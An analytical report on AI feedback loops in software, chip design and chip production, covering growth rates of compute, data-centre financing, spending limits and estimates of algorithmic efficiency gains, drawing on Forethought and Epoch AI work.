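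In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by doing the intellectual work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Factories adopt the new design or method and print better chips, which developers use to train and run better models. This takes many months. An existing factory can often start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimated that it would take about a year to print as many AI chips as already existed. A better printing machine takes longer to have an effect, because ASML has to build it and a factory has to install it.

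In the chip production loop, AI increases the number of chips. Robots mine the materials, build chip factories and run them. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots. Each round takes years because building a new factory takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip technology research, and finally chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI laboratories can collect the training data from their own staff and systems. Chip technology research involves more varied tasks and often requires physical experiments. Much of the knowledge behind it passes from master to apprentice in other companies. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

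AI that thinks much faster than people would not speed up hardware progress by the same factor. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites interviews in which people guessed that an AI chip designer thinking 100 times as fast as a person would make hardware progress two to four times as fast over the next year. Most of the hundredfold advantage would be lost to diminishing returns or to waiting for other steps.

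### How delay limits speed

If each cycle improves AI by a factor of f and takes T years, AI improves by a factor of f^(1/T) a year. Suppose each cycle brings a 1.5-fold gain. AI then improves about fivefold a year if a cycle takes three months, but only 22 per cent a year if it takes two years. After six years, AI has improved about 17,000-fold with the shorter cycle and 3.4-fold with the longer one. To match the shorter cycle, the longer one would need to bring a 26-fold gain each time.

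Companies can overlap design cycles, for example by starting a new chip every year even if each takes two years to design. Customers then get a new chip every year, but the feedback is no quicker, because engineers designing the next chip can only use AI that runs on today's chips.

If each improvement brings the same proportional gain after the same delay, growth is exponential at a steady rate. Growth accelerates only if the gains get larger or the delays get shorter. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much training time would slow a software loop that was already strong enough to accelerate. Its central estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double about five times for the pace of research to double. Doubling the overall pace also requires halving the training time,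 which the developer can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing. The overall pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while training still takes 100 days, and then repeated the simulation with 30-day training runs. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the simulation. These numbers are useful only for comparing the cases.

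| Software doublings needed for the pace of research to double | Months without retraining | Months with 30-day runs at the start | Months with 100-day runs at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The slowdown comes partly from waiting for training and partly from the simulated developer spending half its computing on training, which leaves half as much for research. In every row, retraining delays the explosion without preventing it. Improvements that need no retraining, such as better harnesses, could avoid the delay until they ran out.

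### Replacing the installed chips

A new chip design affects the feedback loop in proportion to its share of all the chips in use. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total stock grows at the same rate and nobody retires old chips, chips sold from today will make up half the stock in nine months. If AI makes all of those new chips 10 per cent better, the stock as a whole will be about 5 per cent better after nine months and 7.5 per cent after eighteen.

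The chip technology loop is faster when the industry is expanding quickly. If the stock of chips doubled only every three years, the first 5 per cent would take three years to arrive, even if engineers designed the chip overnight.

New chips come to dominate sales sooner than they dominate the stock of chips in use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Nvidia's new B300 chip brought in most of the company's AI revenue, while the older H100 brought in less than 10 per cent. Developers may also need years to make full use of a new chip's capabilities. Epoch AI found that new number formats, which let chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, took three to four years to become widely used.

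### The slower loops may be the stronger ones

Davidson and colleagues also give rough odds that each loop would accelerate by itself once AI did all the work in it. These odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column of the table, from a companion note, shows how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each loop could add to effective compute before reaching physical limits.

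| Loop | Main delay | Odds of accelerating by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months | About 50 per cent | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65 per cent | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years | About 80 per cent | About 5 orders of magnitude |

For software, the odds are even because estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of 1. Chip technology has better odds because Davidson and colleagues think its return to research, historically about 5, will probably stay above 1. They put the odds at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together and 90 per cent for all three loops.

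Chip production is different because copying a factory does not use up ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which by itself gives steady exponential growth. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an Epoch AI model of this. If general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000 each, the model's economy grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling about every two and a half years.

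Steady growth with fixed outside inputs seems unlikely in a loop that depends on new ideas, but it is the natural starting assumption for chip production. Small effects could still make growth speed up or slow down. If the robots also improve robot technology, even slightly, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output and growth accelerates. If ores become harder to extract, the output less than doubles and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues think the first effect is more likely to outweigh the second, because innovation has more than made up for scarce materials in the past. But that happened in an economy whose growth also depended on people, so 80 per cent seems a reasonable guess rather than a well-measured estimate.

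### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) bases its software estimate on a comparison with human learning. A person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 operations, and the note assumes a future AI model trained with 10^29. That is 100,000 times as many, so matching human learning efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. Human learning is not ideal either, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, the material is often poor, and evolution had to build brains under biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that overcoming these limitations would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

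Energy limits how far chip technology can improve. Today's chips do about 10^13 operations per joule, and Epoch AI estimates that the current kind of chip could improve this about 200-fold (just over two orders of magnitude). Landauer's limit, a law of physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, which allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, three million times today's figure (about 6.5 orders of magnitude). Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

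For chip production, Forethought considered how much electricity AI chips could use. It estimated that they used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and assumed that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give chips 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

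The energy estimate is the most reliable of the three because the amount of sunlight is well known. The software estimate depends on whether a computer operation does as much as a brain operation, and on a judgement about how much better ideal learning would be than human learning. Forethought also warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physical limits do.

Even if these estimates are far off, both steady growth and runaway growth remain possible. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, 12 orders of magnitude of improvement will take about 25 years. If it doubles every day, which Davidson and colleagues consider a conceivable top speed for effective compute, the same improvement will take 40 days.

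### Gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios for how the loops combine. In the gradual scenario, software progress cannot keep accelerating on its own, and an intelligence explosion needs all three loops. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, software produces a limited burst of progress and then slows. The chip loops then drive progress, slowly at first, before they accelerate too. In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip technology and production, so those loops start fast.

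For several years, the gradual scenario would look like fast growth without an explosion, but that could change. Suppose a full cycle takes two years at first and always brings a 1.5-fold gain, while better technology makes each cycle 10 per cent shorter than the last.

| Years elapsed | Length of the next cycle | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 22 per cent |
| 8 | 14 months | 41 per cent |
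| 13 | 8 months | 79 per cent |
| 16 | 5 months | 168 per cent |
| 18 | 3 months | 430 per cent |

By the last row, the loop that began with two-year cycles is as fast as the three-month loop in the earlier example. If the cycles had stayed at two years, growth would have stayed at 22 per cent. Slow loops therefore produce lasting steady growth only if the cycles don't shorten and the gain from each one stays about the same. Construction times and permits might keep the cycles from shortening for a long time, but they wouldn't keep the gains constant.

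80,000 Hours describes a similar disagreement among forecasters. One camp, which includes many people from computer science, expects steady progress and then a software explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The other, which includes more economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Both camps expect growth to accelerate if AI can do most of the work, so even the second camp's view offers little support for the idea that growth would stay steady.

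### Are the cycles getting shorter?

Chip design has become faster in at least one case, but getting the chips into data centres still takes much longer. OpenAI's Jalapeño went from first hardware code to tape-out in nine months, about half the usual minimum. One cause besides AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, is that OpenAI's partner Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. The companies planned to begin deployment in late 2026, about a year after tape-out. Going from first code to first use would then take about 21 months instead of 30, so halving the design time shortens the whole process by less than a third. Under the plan OpenAI (2025) announced with Broadcom, the last of 10 gigawatts of its custom chips is due at the end of 2029.

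Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A longer run gets more computing out of the same chips, but to finish by a given date it must start earlier, with older algorithms and hardware. If algorithms and hardware together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L produces effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the best length is 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's estimate of the longest sensible run, which it expects frontier models to reach around May 2027, though the date could be off by more than a year either way.

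The same formula suggests that runs would shorten if progress sped up. With algorithms improving tenfold a year, the best length would fall to less than five months, and with efficiency doubling every month it would fall to about six weeks. This favours Forethought's estimate of a 20 per cent delay over its simulation of a sudden start, as long as developers have time to adjust.

The final training run is also only part of the software cycle. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the experiments, the generation of artificial training data and the unreleased models that come before it. Developers can release small updates during the cycle, but frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because some, like Claude Opus 4.8, improve only slightly on the previous model. To shorten the cycle substantially, AI would have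 to speed up the experiments as well as the final run.

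## How fast is computing power growing, and can the growth go on?

Training compute has grown faster than algorithmic efficiency, the other component of effective compute, so chips are the largest outside input to the feedback loop. Estimates of growth in computing power range from 1.4-fold to fivefold a year because they measure different things.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
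|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Total installed AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | Since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
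| Chip performance per dollar | Since 2023 | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| Performance per watt at the largest sites | Since 2024 | 1.4-fold | 23 months |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the rates for training runs, chip sales and performance per dollar. The rate for total capacity comes from Epoch AI's data on chip production, and the rate for supercomputers comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The last row, capacity per watt, is a rough calculation. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* finds that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Capacity per watt must therefore have grown about 1.4-fold a year.

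Training compute can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while, because a developer can use a larger share of its chips for one run and let the run last longer. The cost of a leading run rises about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before. Together, these account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

The training figures are also least certain for recent years, because developers of closed models, whose weights aren't released, rarely publish how much compute they used. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend of fivefold annual growth had continued, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer may have trained a model at that scale, but outsiders can't confirm it.

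Chip sales are easier to follow because chip companies report their revenue. Even so, most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 per cent range whose top is about twice its bottom. It counts capacity in H100 equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. It uses the speeds on the specification sheet, which chips seldom reach in practice. These speeds can also understate progress, because they leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes both in an index of the capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

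### Signs of a slowdown

The total stock grew so fast partly because the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since then, and the growth of the stock must eventually settle at the same rate. It seems to be doing so, since Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and the later figure is 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI finds some evidence that sales growth has slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not brought in any reported revenue by July 2026. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled to two million H100 equivalents.

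Plans for the largest data centres suggest that their growth will slow. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach six million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by then. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so builders have probably already begun most of the sites that could surpass Hyperion by that date, though some may be unknown or may expand. Total capacity could still grow as fast as before, because developers can spread their work over several sites.

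### Better chips, more chips and more money

Between 2019 and 2025, the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs rose faster than the number of chips, at 1.9-fold a year, because the price of hardware per chip rose by nearly a fifth a year.

For the whole industry, it is more useful to separate spending from computing power per dollar. Epoch AI has estimated how much buyers spent on each kind of AI chip in every quarter from 2023 to 2025. Its estimates add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. The last column of the table shows growth in doublings.

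| Year | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought | Part due to better value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold | 15 per cent |
| 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold | 57 per cent |
| Both years | 5.0-fold | 2.3-fold | 12-fold | 35 per cent |

Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in computing capacity in 2024. In 2025 spending grew much more slowly, but capacity kept growing fast because Nvidia's Blackwell chips offered far better value than the H100. (Epoch AI's count in H100 equivalents gives 2.7-fold growth for 2025 rather than 3.1-fold.) Nvidia's accounts show a similar slowdown in spending. Its revenue from computing chips, as listed by Epoch AI, grew 3.4-fold in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and 2.6-fold in the next.

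Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Buyers cannot count on such a jump every year, but a longer comparison gives some support to the average of 49 per cent a year. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also about 49 per cent a year over nine years.

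### If AI doubled the improvement in chips

Suppose AI tools doubled the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, so that it doubled every ten months instead of every twenty. Sales of computing power now grow 2.5-fold a year, which is 1.49 (better value) times 1.68 (more money). The new growth rate would be:

1.49 × 1.49 × 1.68 = 3.7-fold a year

Total capacity would eventually grow at this rate too. It would double in a little over six months instead of nine, and after five years at the new rate it would be about seven times as large as it would otherwise have been. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the yearly improvement is 36 to 66 per cent, which implies growth of between 3.4-fold and 4.2-fold a year.

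AI's contributions to chip design so far fall far short of this. If AI made each two-year generation of chips 10 per cent better than it would otherwise be, capacity would grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

Chips are also only part of the cost of computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre. If AI halved the price of servers without changing their power consumption, the total would fall by 30 per cent, and a dollar would buy 1.4 times as much computing rather than twice as much. Energy-efficient designs would help reduce the remaining costs.

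The effect on AI progress would be even smaller. Raising annual growth from 2.5-fold to 3.7-fold adds nearly 0.6 doublings a year. If training compute sped up by that much, effective compute would grow about 15 per cent faster than with the earlier inputs, which gave 3.8 doublings a year before feedback. This percentage doesn't depend on the loop gain, as long as the gain stays below 1.

The calculation holds spending fixed, but spending would probably change. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes computing costs falling while usage rises even faster, so total spending keeps climbing. Better chips could then attract more spending, which would increase their effect on capacity.

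### The economic loop

A developer can use a better model to fund the next one. Customers buy more of it, or investors expect that they will, and the developer uses the money to rent or buy chips to train a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the extra money may also relieve shortages that would otherwise weaken the purely technical loop.

Anthropic's accounts offer the best test so far, because the company published them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times as much as a year earlier. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, which implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Computing therefore cost considerably more than customers paid in the 2025 period,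 with investors covering the difference, but less than 60 per cent of revenue in the 2026 period. Companies normally have the annual results in a prospectus audited, including the 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), but not interim results like these.

The same reports show a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but most of it comes from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities, so the loss has little bearing on whether customers can pay for chips.

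The economic loop is real, at least at one company, but its strength is hard to know. Anthropic's revenue doubled 3.7 times while its spending on computing doubled 2.1 times. It had to arrange much of that computing in advance, based on what it expected to earn. A large part of the computing serves customers rather than research, so doubling a developer's revenue does not double the chips it has for experiments.

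Anthropic's revenue growth has also slowed within the year. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so it rose 2.4-fold and then 1.5-fold. At the latest quarterly rate, revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year. That is still slightly faster than Anthropic's computing spending, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fourfold a year since 2023.

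Benjamin Todd anticipated this in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic came to make up more of the total. Todd wondered whether Anthropic's growth would fall towards OpenAI's once it could no longer gain market share. One quarter of slower growth is consistent with that but not enough to confirm it.

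The revenue figures for OpenAI are weaker evidence because they are unaudited and come from an unnamed source. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If both reports are right, OpenAI's spending on computing alone is about equal to its revenue, and investors are still paying for much of its growth.

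### Can investors keep paying?

Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion that Musk's SpaceX had raised in June. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107 billion, including private sales of shares. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing. That total would cover more than two and a half years of computing at the current rate, but only about 13 months if the spending kept quadrupling every year.

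The buyers in the private sales included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell chips or computing to AI developers, so some of their money will probably come back to them. This circular financing makes the loop more fragile, because a fall in one company's shares could reduce both the supply of money and the apparent demand for chips. Investors were already nervous in November, when the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October. Before the sale, estimates of Anthropic's fair value had dropped from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

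The hyperscalers, the companies that build and run the largest data centres, are also close to the limit of what they can fund from their own business. Their capital spending quadrupled in about three years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. As of June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations before October. They can spend more by borrowing or drawing on savings, but lenders and shareholders then have more say over how fast computing grows.

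Citing Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson argued in August that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The November share sale and Anthropic's third-quarter results support him. The results suggest that the company had enough money but had trouble finding enough computing at a good price. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that a main cause of the quarter's operating loss was $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones.

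Todd noticed the same scarcity earlier in the year. The price of renting computing power had historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, but then it rose by 30 per cent in four months. When supply cannot keep up, some of the extra revenue goes into higher prices, so the economic loop adds chips more slowly than spending grows. Higher prices encourage suppliers to build more factories and power stations, but that takes years.

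### Memory, power and permission

Memory and packaging, rather than processor dies, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its processor, and a delicate manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins them. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent.

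Memory shortages weaken the case for chip design as a source of fast growth. The best-documented savings from AI are in the physical area that arithmetic circuits take up on the processor. Shrinking those circuits doesn't produce more memory, so when memory is scarce, it may not increase the number of finished AI chips. AI would help more by finding designs that need less memory or by improving how factories make it.

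Power constrains growth more slowly. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per watt 1.4-fold, AI chips' power needs grow about 1.8-fold a year, or nearly 20-fold in five years. Epoch AI puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and compares a gigawatt with the needs of about a million American homes. A trillion dollars would pay for about 26 such sites. If annual spending grew from that level by 70 per cent a year and the price of a site stayed the same, after three years the sites built in a single year would need as much power as 130 million homes, roughly the number in the United States.

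Local opposition can lengthen the two-year building time by delaying permits or power lines. A developer can look for another site, but that takes time, and the places with spare power and willing neighbours will run out first. Opposition could also become national policy. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that investors' worries include growing public hostility to AI and a possible regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027.

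### The size of the economy

Spending on AI computing cannot outgrow the economy forever, even with enough memory, power and permission. A summary of an Epoch AI essay (clawdbytes, 2026) puts AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, though the summary is machine-written and so a weak source for exact figures. That is nearly 1 per cent of world output and 3 per cent of American output. According to the summary, the essay forecasts that computing cannot keep growing fourfold a year, because from 2027 that would require capital spending to more than double every year.

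The arithmetic supports that forecast. With chips improving by 49 per cent a year, spending must grow 2.7-fold each year for computing power to grow fourfold, and 1.7-fold for it to grow 2.5-fold. The table starts from spending of $1 trillion in 2027, compared with world output of a little over $100 trillion.

| Year | Spending if computing grows 2.5-fold a year | Spending if computing grows 4-fold a year |
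|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.8 trillion | $7.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.7 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 2031 | $7.9 trillion | $52 trillion |

Fourfold growth for the whole industry would take about half of today's world output by 2031, which will not happen in any economy like today's. The slower path is conceivable but would still be extraordinary, with nearly 8 per cent of world output going into AI infrastructure.

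Leading developers could keep growing faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of its chips. Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre. If the leading developers together held a quarter of the world's AI computing, and their holdings grew fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold, they would own or rent all of it in just over three years. Their bills would become enormous before then. Anthropic and OpenAI together now spend about $90 billion a year on computing, and two more years of tripling or quadrupling would take that to between $800 billion and $1.4 trillion.

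To pay for this at Anthropic's recent ratio of computing to revenue, the two companies would need 12 to 20 times their present revenue. I would not call this impossible, since Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold in a year, but that growth started from less than $3 billion. Growing that fast from over $100 billion would mean taking over a noticeable part of the world's paid work.

Better chips would ease the problem. If AI doubled the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, fourfold growth would need only 1.8 times as much money each year, and spending in 2031 would be about $11 trillion instead of $52 trillion. AI could also make the economy grow faster, which would raise the ceiling on spending. But the money has to be spent before most of that growth arrives, and a data centre started in 2027 won't add to economic output until about 2029. In its overview of trends, Epoch AI nonetheless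 expects the growth in training compute, costs and power to continue through 2030.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Feedback below the threshold only multiplies the growth of outside inputs, so if that growth slows, progress eventually slows in the same proportion. The table applies this to the inputs given earlier, where training compute grows by 2.2 doublings a year and research effort by 1.6. It assumes a return to research of 1 and a slowdown at the start of 2027 that takes full effect at once.

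| Date of a milestone on the old trend | Date if training compute grows half as fast | Date if research effort also grows half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Mid-2028 | End of 2028 |
| End of 2029 | Early 2031 | End of 2032 |
| End of 2032 | Mid-2035 | End of 2038 |

The delays are negligible for the nearest milestone but very large for the most distant one. The last column gives the better estimates if researchers need more chips to benefit from more staff or better AI. In practice, progress would take a year or two to slow fully, so the dates would be somewhat earlier than those shown.

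The calculation treats the supply of chips as an outside input. To the extent that revenue pays for chips, the economic loop would make a slowdown worse. Slower progress would disappoint some customers and investors, who would then spend less, leaving developers with fewer chips to train the next model.

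## How fast are algorithms improving, and does that depend on compute?

Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from how much models have improved beyond what their extra training compute would explain. If the supply of chips stopped growing, better algorithms would have to provide all further growth in effective compute.

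### Crediting the remainder to algorithms

Economists measure technological progress as the growth in output that remains after accounting for added workers and machines. AI researchers measure algorithmic progress similarly. They estimate how much capability rises with training compute when methods stay the same, subtract that from the total improvement, and attribute the rest to algorithms.

Suppose one model scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and another, released two years later with four times the training compute, scores 150. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, gaining 20 points through compute alone would take a 21.5-fold increase. Compute rose only fourfold, which leaves a factor of 5.4 for algorithms, or 2.3-fold a year.

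The estimate depends heavily on how many points a tenfold increase in compute is assumed to add. The same two models would imply that efficiency grew fivefold a year if a tenfold increase added only 10 points, and 1.6-fold a year if it added 20.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, applies the method to two real models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Judging by how scores rose with compute among OpenAI's other models, the improvement is equivalent to a two- to fivefold gain in efficiency every year.

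Comparing a single pair of models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise 240 million-fold. Researchers therefore fit trends through many models, though they often have to guess how much compute each one used.

### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They studied hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that pretraining efficiency grew about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a 2025 guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a finding of about threefold from a study of falling prices for open models.

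Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the method to models that had taken different tests. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, so a model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Some models were tested on several benchmarks, which links the easy benchmarks to the hard ones and puts all the models and benchmarks on one scale. The ECI is a rescaled version of that scale. In the main calculation, efficiency grows about sixfold a year, but an alternative fit to the same kind of data gives 20-fold.

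Ho's own best guess in the 2026 essay is tenfold, which includes training after pretraining. A single large advance may explain part of the difference from the earlier threefold figure. The essay cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a gain equivalent to about ten times the compute on some benchmarks. If that gain arrived within two years, it alone would raise threefold annual growth to more than ninefold, and growth would fall back afterwards. Comparisons of training compute also leave out the higher cost of running reasoning models.

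The highest estimate is for a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher traced the successive models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median rate across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

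A commenter on the full post suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high average. Scher removed both, which lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. The commenter withdrew that objection but still objected, among other things, that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the commenter's forecast implied a roughly 13-fold fall in compute over the following year.

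Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation can give a laboratory AI researchers that are cheaper to run, but it needs a better model to copy, so it cannot by itself improve on the best existing models.

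| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mostly pretraining, with benchmarks on a common scale | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| All training, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Catching up with existing models, Scher's overall expectation | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The first two ranges are 95 per cent intervals and the last two are 80 per cent intervals, and none covers every source of error. Parker Whitfill, whom Ho's essay cites, showed that the results are biased if developers with better algorithms also use more compute, or less. For example, when the best developers also run the largest training runs, a statistical fit attributes to compute some of the gains that came from their algorithms. Whitfill's correction could lower the estimated growth rate in one of Ho's papers by up to a factor of nine.

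### Removing the improvements one at a time

Tenfold growth a year in algorithmic efficiency would also be puzzling because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 look fairly similar. The two models came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments to find the source of the gains. The researchers took a small Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent. The parts included the optimiser, the schedule for training step sizes and the way the model represents word order. They then measured how much more compute the older version needed to predict text equally well.

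Individually, most of the tested changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, including replacing an older architecture called the LSTM, they made the modern system 7.9 times as efficient. This is less than the 21.7 times given by multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements partly do the same job. After adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain found in the 2024 study.

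They then trained both architectures at a range of sizes. A model's prediction error has a minimum that no method can remove, and the error above that minimum falls as compute rises:

error above the minimum = constant × compute^(−b)

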